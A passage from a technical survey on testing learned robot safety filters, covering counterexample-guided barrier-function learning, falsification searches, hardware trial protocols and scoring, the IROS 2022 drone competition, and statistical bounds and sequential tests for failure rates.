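Here $\dot V$ is the rate of change of $V$ under the controller, and the first part leaves out a tiny region around the resting point to avoid numerical trouble. Any state $x$ that satisfies this is a counterexample. It goes into the training data, the network trains again, and the loop repeats until the solver finds no counterexample in the region. The solver can sometimes return a state that only just fails to be a counterexample, but it never misses a real one, so finding none proves that none exists. The problem is NP-hard, so solving time can grow very quickly with the size of the network and the number of state variables.

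The same loop works for barrier functions. Suppose a robot can brake at 2 m/s² and must stay half a metre from a wall, with $p$ its distance to the wall and $v$ its approach speed. Suppose also that the network has learned $h = p - 0.5 - 0.3v$. The solver might return the state $p = 1.1$ m and $v = 2$ m/s, where $h = 0$. Even at full braking, $h$ changes at $-2 + 0.3 \times 2 = -1.4$ per second, so the robot leaves the supposedly safe set. It needs 1 m to stop but has only 0.6 m before the half-metre limit. After more rounds the network should approach $h = p - 0.5 - v^2/4$, which includes the true braking distance, and the solver will find no more counterexamples.

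On a floor that halves the robot's braking to 1 m/s², the state $p = 1.5$ m and $v = 2$ m/s still has $h = 0$, so it belongs to the verified safe set. But the robot now needs 2 m to stop, and it hits the wall at $\sqrt{4 - 2 \times 1 \times 1.5} = 1$ m/s. The solver searched every state in the region, but it used the dry floor's braking rate for all of them. A learned model can have the same kind of error even when the floor hasn't changed.

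The solver can also search over the dynamics. If the search covers every braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s², the solver will reject the function above, and the network will have to move towards $h = p - 0.5 - v^2/2$. This covers the slippery floor, but at 2 m/s the robot must now start braking 2.5 m from the wall instead of 1.5 m. Someone still has to assume that the braking rate will never fall below 1 m/s².

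In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) use recorded single steps of the system instead of a model. They divide the state space into small cells, with a recorded state at each corner, and require the barrier condition to hold at the corners with a margin. The margin is the product of the barrier function's steepness, the cell size and a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the next state can change when the current state and action change. The guarantee requires knowing that constant. Smaller cells allow a smaller margin, but halving their width takes about four times as many recorded states in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. They demonstrate the method on two-dimensional systems. The recordings describe the system only as it was when they were made, so a change such as a new floor requires new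 recordings.

Repair from runtime monitoring relies only on observed behaviour, without a proof. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, ran a learned controller and its barrier function in a simulator treated as a black box. A monitor recorded every state at which the robot was unsafe or the barrier function broke one of its conditions, and they retrained both networks on those states. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, monitored 1,000 runs, and measured the result on 50 more.

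| | Time outside the unsafe region | Time the barrier function met its rate condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 96.61% | Not applicable |
| Retrained on states flagged by the barrier function too | 99.13% | 90.66% |

Checking the barrier function led to a larger improvement from fewer states (548 compared with 878), probably because it flags dangerous states before the drone reaches the unsafe region. The repaired drone still spends 0.87 per cent of the time in that region, which is about one second of each two-minute run, down from about seven. Yu and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing about the repaired networks. They measured the improvement in the same simulator that supplied the training data, so the result doesn't show how the drone would perform with a heavier parcel.

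### Three objections

Many counterexamples can be unrealistic, because a program that only minimises a number may choose implausible conditions, such as a cart with no motor force. Sensible ranges help, such as the lightest and heaviest payloads in a warehouse's records, and so does adaptive stress testing's preference for likely disturbances. The tester has to fix the ranges before the search, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss unwelcome failures as unrealistic.

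A realistic counterexample can also be unimportant. If the drone is 3 per cent too heavy and its height sensor reads 1 cm too high, a descent at 3 m/s stops 0.7 cm above the floor. A descent at 0.5 m/s is a counterexample, with a value of −1.0 cm, but the drone touches down at only 0.4 m/s. A specification meant to prevent damage should limit impact speed.

Simulator error is harder to deal with because it can both produce failures that the real robot would never have and hide failures that the robot would have. Replaying counterexamples on the real system, as Kötz and colleagues do in their fourth step, removes the false failures but can't recover the hidden ones. It also means deliberately trying to crash a real robot.

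Kim reports a large gap between results in two simulators. GR00T N1.6, a 3-billion-parameter robot model from Nvidia, succeeded in 97.65 per cent of attempts on a benchmark in the MuJoCo simulator after fine-tuning on data from that benchmark. The same version succeeded in none of 68 scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. Kim attributes this to the change of simulator, but the objects, scenes and camera placement changed too. All seven learned models scored zero, so there could also be a fault in how Kim connected them to the simulator. Kim rules that out because the scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios, but that controller, unlike the learned models, doesn't choose its actions from camera images. The result is a good reason to repeat a search in a second simulator, though it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to physics.

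The last objection is that failing to find a counterexample does not prove a controller safe. In the competition, Ψ-TaLiRo found no counterexample to the 4 per cent specification in 20 attempts, ten for each way of shaping the input. At 1,500 simulations per attempt, that would be up to 30,000 simulations. Kötz and colleagues found a counterexample to the same specification in every attempt, after two or three simulations. A tester who had used only Ψ-TaLiRo might have concluded that the magnet's controller was safe.

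A search that finds no failures is still informative if the same search can find failures the tester knows exist. The tester could plant a failure, for example by shrinking the filter's margin until the filter must fail, and check that the search finds it within its budget. Passing this check is evidence that the search works, but it doesn't bound the filter's failure rate, because a statistical bound requires runs drawn at random from the conditions of use.

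### What to report, and how often anyone does

A report of a falsification test should state the ranges searched, the number of runs and the number of failures found. Readers need the ranges to tell whether the search included the dangerous conditions, as the example of the drone's mass shows, and they need the number of runs because "no counterexample found" could follow ten runs or ten thousand. The specification, the search method, the shape of any input signals and the number of repeated searches also affect the result.

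For the drone, a useful report, with invented counts, might read: "We varied the speed from 0.5 to 3 m/s and the mass from 0.9 to 1.1 times the nominal value. Ten searches of 30 runs each found 140 violations in total. The lowest value was −5.6 cm, at 3 m/s and 1.1 times the nominal mass, and the lightest drone that failed had 1.05 times the nominal mass." The 140 violations in 300 runs would not mean that the filter fails 47 per cent of the time, because the program was designed to search for failures.

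Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on learned safety filters use falsification tools. The filter studies in safe-control-gym and SPARK used preset or random perturbations. Ghosh and colleagues call their attacks on the SPARK filters adversarial, but they preset the noise levels and delays and didn't use a program to search for the worst ones. The search methods in this section were mostly tested on controllers without a filter. As with the missing disturbance sweeps, computing time is unlikely to explain the lack of searches in simple simulators, since 1,500 cart-pole runs would take only about six minutes, not counting the time for the filter and the search program.

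## How trials on real robots are run and scored

A filter that passes every search for failures in a simulator has been tested only under the simulator's physics, so testers eventually have to put it on a real robot. There they can't restart from exactly the same state, because batteries drain, the light changes, and a person puts the obstacles back by hand. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend practices for dealing with this. They tested learned controllers for robot arms, not safety filters, but most of their advice carries over.

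### Writing the failure criterion first

Three members of a research team watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. The criterion "The robot poured the ice into the sink" allows either verdict, so the team recommends also requiring that the cup end up on the table without tipping over. The designer of the behaviour should write the criterion and somebody else should apply it, because an evaluator who didn't write it will notice its gaps.

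A usable criterion for the slow wheeled robot might be "The run fails if the motion-capture cameras place any part of the robot less than 0.5 m from the wall in two consecutive readings." This specifies the limit, the instrument and the tolerance for a single bad reading. The instrument matters because the filter's estimate of the robot's position can be wrong. With a distance sensor that always reads 30 cm too long, the robot in the earlier example stops 5 cm inside the forbidden zone, but its log places it 25 cm outside, so anyone scoring from the log would pass the run.

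Papers rarely share success criteria. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that 98 of 113 papers on robot hands state a success criterion, and that no two state the same one. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation.

Evaluators also need to answer more than one question about each run of a filter test. In one comparison, Kress-Gazit and colleagues counted a run as a success if an energy bar ended up on a tray, and deliberately ignored collisions with other objects. That is reasonable for comparing grasping skills but useless for testing a filter. Their pancake-flipping test used a better method, in which the evaluator answered a list of yes-or-no questions during each run. One controller served the pancake in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake every time and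 never collided with anything. Another succeeded in 11 of 17 runs but collided in 2. A list for a filter could include whether the robot broke the limit, whether it reached its goal, whether the filter intervened or found no solution, and whether anyone stopped the run.

### Matching the starts and mixing the order

Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two controllers that fold a T-shirt. They laid out the shirt in five starting arrangements and ran each controller five times from each one. The controllers succeeded in 72 and 80 per cent of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements, so the remaining counts follow by subtraction:

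| | Three easy arrangements | Two hard arrangements | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 15 of 15 | 3 of 10 | 18 of 25 |
| Controller B | 15 of 15 | 5 of 10 | 20 of 25 |

If a laboratory had tested A only on the easy arrangements and B only on the hard ones, it would have reported success rates of 100 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B. With the arrangements swapped, it would have reported 30 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. To prevent this, the team gives A and B the same starting arrangements, either by overlaying an image of the earlier scene on the live camera picture or by marking positions in the scene.

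For a filter, the natural design is to run every starting condition at least twice, once with the filter on and once with it off, in random order. Randomizing the order helps keep slow changes, such as battery drain, from biasing the comparison. In the descending-drone example, a 3 per cent loss of thrust used up more than half of the mass error that the filter could tolerate. If all the unfiltered flights came first, on fresh batteries, and the filtered flights came later, on partly drained ones, failures caused by the batteries would be wrongly attributed to the filter.

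After their laboratory was reorganised, the shirt-folding team tested controller A again, and it failed in all eight runs, two from each of four starting arrangements. It had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from the same arrangements, including all ten from two of them. Because the starting arrangements matched, the team could suspect the room rather than the shirt, but they do not identify what had changed. In a stress test of a filter, an accidental shift of that size could hide the effect of a deliberate one. A few undisturbed reference runs in every session would reveal such a shift.

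Two later projects adopted much of this protocol to compare learned controllers. One is the Toyota Research Institute's 2025 study of large behaviour models, which are controllers trained on many tasks. It compared controllers blind within the same session, with 50 real runs per condition, according to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026). PhAIL is the other project, a public benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects from one bin to another. It tests four learned models on four kinds of object, and its data include 396 runs by a human operating the same arm remotely.

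PhAIL relies on random order rather than recreating each starting scene for every model, and it records where the camera and the bins stood. GR00T N1.6 completed 57.8 per cent of its work when the external camera and the receiving bin were on the same side, and 35.6 per cent when they were on opposite sides, where the other bin partly blocked the view. Its closest rival, OpenPI, completed 51.1 and 45.0 per cent. Which model did better depended on where the camera stood, and Arkhangelskiy notes that a human operator would not notice such a change.

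### Who knows what, and who writes it down

In PhAIL, software randomly picks which model runs next. The operator doesn't know which one and may intervene only by triggering a safety stop. Scoring was harder to blind, because the one person who reviewed videos of about 42 per cent of the episodes could have recognised a model from how smoothly it moved or how it gripped.

Scorers can easily tell when a filter is on, because the robot slows down near the wall. The best remedy is to have a program apply the written criterion to the position log, so that the scorer's guess doesn't affect the result. The operator at the emergency stop can still bias the trial, because someone who thinks the filter is off will probably press the button sooner. This ends unfiltered runs before they become violations and makes the filter look less useful than it is.

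Kress-Gazit and colleagues also separate the people who demonstrate the task to the robot from those who evaluate the robot, because demonstrators know how to set up the scene for success. Similarly, the engineer who tuned a filter's $\gamma$ and margin $c$ knows which approach angles cause trouble and may unintentionally avoid them during testing.

The log should cover every run that began, including aborted ones, with the reason for each abort. PhAIL publishes video, sensor data and event times for every run, so readers can check it for mistakes. At least one set of its figures appears to be inconsistent. The headline results give safety stops in 4.2 per cent of GR00T's episodes, 2.0 per cent for a model called ACT and 18.6 per cent for SmolVLA, while an appendix gives 2.9, 0 and 12.2 per cent. Arkhangelskiy doesn't explain the difference, but a reader can recount the stops from the published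 runs.

Finally, somebody should describe each failure in words. In the energy-bar test, the two controllers succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, which is no real difference. But in 6 of its 7 failures, the first didn't grasp the bar or dropped it, while the second picked up the bar every time and failed by taking it to the wrong place. Two filters with equal violation counts could also need different repairs. One might brake too late because its model overestimates friction, and the other might find no solution in narrow gaps. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also ask for the frequency of each kind of failure, with photographs or video.

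### Producing a shift and measuring it

They also recommend stating whether the starting conditions resemble the training data or deliberately depart from it. Stress tests do the latter, so the tester needs to record how large the departure is. Reporting only that "we added a payload" or "we turned on a fan" leaves out the size of the shift, and without it nobody can repeat the test or locate a breaking point.

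Added weight is the easiest change to measure, but the drone in the earlier example fails at just 1.048 times its assumed mass. If that mass is 30 g, the extra load is about 1.4 g, so a scale that rounds to whole grams is too coarse. The load's position also matters, because weight on one arm tilts the drone.

For a changed floor, the tester can drive the robot at a known speed $v$, brake fully and measure the stopping distance $d$. The deceleration is $v^2/2d$, so a robot that stops from 1 m/s in 25 cm brakes at 2 m/s², and one that takes 50 cm brakes at 1 m/s². For wind, the tester can measure the air speed at several points along the path, since a fan's rated speed is a poor guide to the air speed two metres away. For a changed scene, recording how far each object moved is enough. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with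 Remote Sim2real*, using a drone course in Toronto where each obstacle stood up to 20 cm from its stated position along each horizontal axis.

The barrier loss $Y_t$ directly measures how hard the shift is for the filter, whereas these measurements don't and are in different units. After each run, the tester can compute it by feeding the logged states and actions into the filter's own model and finding how far the real $h$ fell short of the prediction at each step. If the margin is 5 cm and a fan raises the largest loss from 2 to 4 cm, the filter's guarantee still covers the loss, and the tester needs a stronger fan to exceed the margin.

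### The same actions with the filter on and off

A paired comparison should change only the filter, but once the filter overrides an action, the robot ends up in a different state and the nominal controller proposes different actions.

Testers can record the nominal actions once and replay them with the filter on and off, so that both conditions get the same inputs. This works only for short manoeuvres on stable robots. For example, the recorded actions might drive a wheeled robot 3 m down a corridor and then turn it left through a door. With the filter on, the robot slows down for a trolley and has covered only 2.4 m when the recorded turn arrives, so it turns towards the wall beside the door. The filter must then prevent a collision that the unfiltered robot never faced. A drone can't replay recorded motor commands for long even without a filter, because it needs constant correction to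 stay in the air.

For longer runs, the tester can keep the controller, starting state and any random seed the same with and without the filter, and accept that the actions will drift apart after the first override. As in a simulator, the tester can also log where the filter would have intervened during the unfiltered runs. The first such moment in a run is the most useful, because until then the two conditions differ only by noise, and the rest of the run shows what happens without the override. If the robot stays within the limit, the override was probably unnecessary.

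A robot running without its filter could crash into a solid obstacle, so the limit should be a line in software with empty floor behind it, or a wall of soft foam. The unfiltered runs also show whether the test is hard enough. If 20 of them produce no violation, 20 clean runs with the filter on are very weak evidence that it works. Kushwaha and Biron's position-holding task had this problem.

### Scoring a run that somebody stopped

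Hardware tests need a way to end a run before the robot does damage, such as a tether, a net, an emergency stop or a person's hand. Leaving interrupted runs out of the results is usually a mistake, even though no one knows how they would have ended. People stop robots when they look dangerous, so the omitted runs would tend to be the ones most likely to have failed.

A trial that ends in an emergency stop is best judged by whether the filter could still have prevented the violation when the operator intervened. The robot from the earlier examples needs 1 m to brake from 2 m/s. If the operator stops it at that speed 0.8 m from the obstacle, the filter could no longer have prevented a collision, even if the stronger emergency brakes did. If the operator stops it at 1.5 m, the filter might still have acted in time, but there is no way to know whether it would have.

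| How the run ended | Suggested score |
|---|---|
| The robot crossed the limit before anyone intervened | Filter failure |
| Someone stopped it when it could no longer avoid a violation | Filter failure |
| Someone stopped it when the filter could still have acted | Undecided |
| A net caught it | Filter failure if the net hangs beyond the limit |
| A tether pulled tight | Score the state just before the pull |
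| The battery or the tracking cameras failed | Separate category, with the cause |

The tester can count the undecided runs first as violations and then as non-violations, which gives a range. Suppose 30 filtered runs include 2 violations and 3 undecided stops. The violation rate is between 2 and 5 out of 30, or 7 to 17 per cent. Dropping the three undecided runs would give 2 out of 27, or 7 per cent, with no sign that the rate could be higher. A battery failure belongs in its own category only if it had nothing to do with the filter. Shorter flight times caused by constant braking would count against the filter.

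Good trial design keeps the number of undecided runs small. At 2 m/s, a robot travels another metre during an operator's half-second reaction time, so cautious operators press stop early and create more undecided runs. If a software limit is set well in front of the real net, the violation is logged before anyone has to press stop. Stopping the robot by hand is the worst option where the filter relies on a camera or a laser scanner, because the filter reacts to the person reaching for the robot as an obstacle.

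### PhAIL's infinite completion times

Arkhangelskiy solves the missing-run problem by giving failures a time, so that runs without any success stay in the data. Let $T$ be the time the robot takes to complete one operation, which in PhAIL means moving one object. For a success, $T$ is the actual time. If the object falls out of the workspace, lies dropped at the end of the run or triggers a safety stop, the robot can't recover and $T = \infty$. If time runs out, the operation is "censored", which means that $T$ is known only to be longer than the time observed.

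The main result is the curve $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, the share of operations that the robot has completed by time $t$. For the two invented methods from the section on crowded scenes, A's curve reaches 50 per cent at 20 seconds and 100 per cent at 40. B's curve reaches 50 per cent at 22 seconds and stays there, so the crashes that made its average time look good now appear as a gap below 100 per cent.

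The same rule would suit filter failures, with some changes. An average can't include infinity, so to get a single number PhAIL counts each failure as a capped time of 240 seconds. That cap is about five times the value at which SAFTER and SEA-Nav would tie on the Medium-Shift map, so SAFTER would win easily, with an average of 52 seconds against 126. A cap below the tie value would reverse the order, so testers should publish the whole curve and state the cap.

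Overcautious filters can also inflate the estimated completion rate. PhAIL censors timeouts because a slow robot was still working when time ran out, but a robot that its filter has frozen in place will never finish. Suppose eight of ten robots finish in 20 seconds, and the operator aborts the two frozen ones after 10 seconds. PhAIL uses Kaplan-Meier, the standard estimator for censored data, which removes the aborted runs from the count at 10 seconds. All eight remaining runs then finish, so the estimated completion rate is 100 per cent. If the operator had let the frozen robots stand until a 60-second limit, the estimate at 20 seconds would have been the correct 80 per cent. Testers should therefore let frozen runs reach the time limit or record their completion times as infinite.

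PhAIL also scores each operation rather than each run, so an arm that moves nine objects and then triggers a safety stop has nine finite times and one infinite one. For a filter, a violation should mark the whole run, because otherwise its effect on the score shrinks as the run gets longer. Violations also need a separate count, because an infinite time can also mean a dropped object. Arkhangelskiy reports these causes separately for the same reason. In the appendix figures, ACT lost the most objects, in 5.7 per cent of operations, but had no safety stops, while SmolVLA had the most stops.

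### The IROS 2022 competition

Few public tests have put many teams' controllers through the same disturbances in simulation and then on hardware. The Safe Robot Learning Competition at the 2022 IROS conference did, using safe-control-gym for simulation and a Crazyflie drone for hardware. Entrants wrote a controller or planner to fly the drone through a series of gates to a target without touching anything, so the competition tested whole controllers, not safety filters alone. It had 36 registered teams and 9 in the final phase, according to the organisers' page, Dynamic Systems Lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition* (2022).

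| Level | Mass and inertia | Gates and obstacles | New values each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulated) | As stated | As stated | No |
| 1 (simulated) | Random error | As stated | No |
| 2 (simulated) | Random error | Random error | No |
| 3 (simulated) | Random error | Random error | Yes |
| Hardware | Those of the real drone | Errors added on purpose | No |

The organisers' articles describe these levels by type but do not give sizes, which are set in the competition's configuration files. According to the copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, each controller received the distributions of the random errors in advance, but not the actual values. The organisers chose the scoring seed only at the time of the competition, so teams could not tune to it. They also planned a tie-break that would repeatedly increase the errors and disturbances by 50 per cent, alternating with extra gates.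 This is close to a sweep up to the breaking point, which the published filter studies lack.

Only runs without a collision or violation counted, and the fastest of those earned the most points. The organisers judged safety on the last episode of each level. They had announced that they would also check for violations during learning, but under the final rules a controller could crash in its practice episodes without losing safety points.

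The top three teams earned these points for safe and fast flight:

| Team | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ekuflie | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| USTC | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Ekuflie led at the two hardest simulated levels but came last of the three teams on the real drone. H² came last at the easy levels but won on the real drone. It also won overall, with extra points for using little data and computing time.

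The gap between simulated and real flights came mostly from computing time, not aerodynamics. In the competition described in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the simulator put no hard limit on how long a controller could compute between steps. On the real drone, Ekuflie's controller ran out of time for its optimisation and fell back on a more conservative approach, while USTC's lagged a few seconds behind its simulated flight. USTC had trained a network on logs from 16 flights to estimate the drone's true mass during flight, but that correction could not help with late commands. A safety filter that solves an optimisation at every step could have the same problem, and a simulator that pauses until the filter finishes will not reveal it.

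Safety carried over from simulation to real flights better than the finalists' ranking did. The organisers flew each of the three finalists' controllers ten times in simulation and ten times in reality, and report that all three transferred well in safety. The flight paths matched simulation less closely than in the organisers' own preparation, when seven test controllers, with 30 real flights each, deviated by less than 5 cm on average. Ekuflie, which had the smallest deviation of the finalists, was off by 21, 19 and 7 cm along the three axes.

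In the Toronto course that followed in 2023, all eight student teams completed the track. Each had three attempts, and only the fastest safe one counted. This scoring suits a race but is a poor measure of safety, because a controller that crashes in 30 per cent of its attempts still has a 97 per cent chance of at least one clean flight in three. Teetaert and colleagues then repeated five teams' flights five times each. The real path was about 9 cm from the simulated one on average, but the largest deviation in a flight averaged about 31 cm, so 10 cm of clearance around each obstacle would not have been enough. Some fast trajectories that had passed in simulation ended in crashes. The organisers plan to add stress evaluations to the software and a warning when a flight approaches the limits of what the simulator can represent.

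## How many runs a failure rate needs

A filter that completes 20 hardware trials without a violation may still fail often. If it fails in one run out of ten, it has a 12 per cent chance ($0.9^{20}$) of completing 20 independent runs without a failure. A record with no failures therefore puts only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit depends on the number of runs.

### When the filter never failed

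Let $p$ be the true failure rate. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
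| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a filter's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure, or about ten hours of testing at two minutes per run. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 100 hours. These percentages are upper bounds on the failure rate, not estimates of it. A filter with 20 clean runs may never fail, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 13 per cent.

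### When it failed a few times

With $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the exact binomial interval has a lower end $p_L$ and an upper end $p_U$ that solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^i(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^i(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.025.$$

The two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from the failure rate at which the chance of $k$ or more failures is 2.5 per cent to the rate at which the chance of $k$ or fewer is 2.5 per cent.

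The invented trial from the discussion of emergency stops had 2 violations and 3 undecided stops in 30 runs. If none of the undecided runs would have ended in a violation, there were 2 failures, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 22.1 per cent. If all three would have, there were 5 failures, and the interval runs from 5.6 to 34.7 per cent. Without knowing how the undecided runs would have ended, the tester can claim only that the rate is between 0.8 and 34.7 per cent.

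Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval and calculates that estimating a rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 real runs in the worst case, when the rate is near 50 per cent. That is precise enough for comparing grasping skills, but for a filter that fails 5 per cent of the time, an error of 10 points would be twice the failure rate.

### Finding a shift and certifying safety

Exposing a large shift takes far fewer runs. The shirt-folding controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then in none of 8 after the laboratory was rearranged, is an example. If nothing had changed, the 13 successes would be scattered at random among all 28 runs, and the chance that the last eight contained none of them would be

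$$\binom{15}{8}\Big/\binom{28}{8} = \frac{6{,}435}{3{,}108{,}105} \approx 0.002.$$

Even four failures in a row would have had only a 3 per cent chance of happening, so a tester can find out in a morning that a fan or a wet floor ruins a filter.

Small differences between low rates are much harder to detect. To compare failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with $n$ independent runs in each arm, a standard formula is

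$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is really there.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 15 |
| 5% and 30% | 36 |
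| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

The formula is rough for the smallest counts, but smaller differences clearly take far more runs to detect. Eight runs can be enough to detect that a filter has collapsed, while detecting that a new filter halves a 10 per cent failure rate takes 870 runs in total.

Testing both controllers from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can distinguish two controllers whose success rates differ by 20 points, if exactly one controller succeeds in 30 per cent of the pairs. If they disagree in half of the pairs, the number rises to 96. An unpaired comparison of 40 with 60 per cent needs 97 runs per controller, so pairing helps only when the same starts tend to be hard for both. Abuelsamen's 30 per cent is an assumption, since papers on robot hands don't report how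 often controllers disagree.

Abuelsamen's proposed protocol, which nobody has yet run, has the same asymmetry. It uses 40 runs under each kind of perturbation to rank the perturbations by how much they hurt, but requires 101 runs with a particular perturbation and 101 without it before anyone claims that it hurts.

### What breaks the formulas

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent, that conditions stay fixed, and that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Testers can easily break these assumptions without noticing.

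Suppose a tester arranges the obstacles in 10 ways, runs the filter 10 times in each layout and sees no violation. If the layout alone decides whether the filter fails, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 25.9 per cent instead of 3.0. In less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of runs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per layout and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 100 runs count as about 27 independent runs. But $\rho$ can't be estimated when no run fails, because all the outcomes are the same, so the cautious choice is to count each layout once. Abuelsamen applies this reasoning to unseen objects, where a claim accurate to 10 percentage points needs 93 different objects, however many times the robot tries each one.

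Tuning a filter on the test conditions can produce a clean record by chance, because the engineer keeps the setting that did best. Suppose an engineer tries ten settings of $\gamma$ and $c$, each with a true failure rate of 10 per cent. Each setting has a 12 per cent chance of 20 clean runs, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record is 73 per cent. To avoid this, the engineer can stop tuning and then test the chosen setting on fresh runs.

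Stopping when the result looks good has a similar effect. To show at the 95 per cent level that a filter fails in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, a tester needs 29 runs with no failures, or at most 1 failure in 46 runs, 2 in 61 or 3 in 76. A tester who uses only one of these rules, chosen in advance, has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a filter with a 10 per cent failure rate. If the tester starts with 29 runs and adds more to try the next rule each time one isn't met, that chance rises to about 10 per cent.

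Miscounted failures also undermine the arithmetic. Some laboratories now use a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) to judge from video whether a run succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges leaned towards "success" when the evidence was unclear, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact. Filter tests often need to establish whether a robot touched something. If a judge missed half of all violations, a filter that fails in one run out of ten would appear to complete 20 runs without a failure 36 per cent of the time, instead of 12 per cent.

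The most serious mistake is to measure a failure rate under one shift and apply it to another. The descending drone from the earlier example stays off the floor at any mass up to 1.048 times the assumed one. A tester who makes 300 flights at 1.03 times the assumed mass can correctly report a failure rate below 1 per cent for that mass, but at 1.05 times the drone hits the floor on every flight.

### Looking at the results along the way

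Testers want to stop early because hardware runs are slow. A sequential test lets them look at the results after every run by accounting for the extra looks in advance. A crude version would split the 5 per cent error allowance equally among the tester's four looks, 1.25 per cent each. The filter would then need 42 clean runs to pass at the first look, instead of 29, but the total chance of wrongly passing it would stay below 5 per cent.

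Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a more efficient version called STEP for comparing two controllers by success or failure. The tester fixes the error allowance and a maximum number of trials before starting, then proceeds as follows:

1. Run each controller once, from starting conditions drawn independently from the same distribution.
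2. Update the two success counts and the number of trials.
3. Look up that combination in a precomputed rule, which either declares one controller better or calls for another trial.
4. If the maximum arrives without a decision, declare no winner.

The rule must keep the total chance of declaring the new controller better, summed over all the looks, within the allowance for every pair of true success rates at which it is no better. The designers also choose how quickly to use up the allowance. Using more of it early ends easy comparisons sooner but leaves less for close ones. STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than other leading methods. It saved most in the hardest comparisons, and in one comparison across several tasks it saved more than 160 simulated runs.

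The two arms could be runs with the filter on and runs with it off. Snyder and colleagues also note that both arms can be the same controller under two sets of conditions, which would make STEP a test for shift. The test determines which rate is higher but does not bound either one, so a lower failure rate in the comparison is no evidence that a filter is safe enough.

Abuelsamen describes later work by Snyder's group that scores trials on partial progress instead of success or failure. Graded scoring cut hardware trials by about 45 per cent, and a gap that took 80 yes-or-no trials to establish took 18. The robustness value is a natural graded score for a filter, but comparing averages could rank the wrong filter higher. A filter that usually stays 30 cm clear but goes 5 cm past the limit in one run out of 20 has an average margin of 28 cm, so it would rank above one that always stays 10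 cm clear.

### Certifying a margin while the robot runs

In October 2026, Trakas and colleagues applied sequential testing inside a running filter, to decide when its margin $c$ can shrink. For each candidate margin, the filter keeps a running score $E$, which starts at 1. After every control step it updates the score:

$$E_{t} = E_{t-1}\,\big[1+\lambda(\alpha - Z_{t-1})\big].$$

Here $Z_{t-1}$ is 1 if the barrier loss at the previous step exceeded the candidate margin and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk per step, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each observation counts. If the true risk were at least $\alpha$ at every step, the factor in brackets would average at most 1, so $E$ would not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $E$ ever reaches $1/\delta$ would then be at most $\delta$, however often anyone checks. Scores with this property are called e-values. When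 $E$ reaches $1/\delta$, the filter certifies the margin.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, every clean step (one without an exceedance) multiplies $E$ by 1.05, and every exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. $E$ reaches the threshold of 20 after 62 clean steps, or after 74 clean steps if there is one exceedance along the way. With $\lambda$ at its largest permitted value, $1/(1-\alpha)$, $E$ reaches the threshold after only 29 clean steps, the same number as the zero-failure bound, but a single exceedance before then sets $E$ to zero permanently. A smaller $\lambda$ therefore requires more clean steps but tolerates an occasional exceedance. Trakas and colleagues average the scores from several values of $\lambda$.

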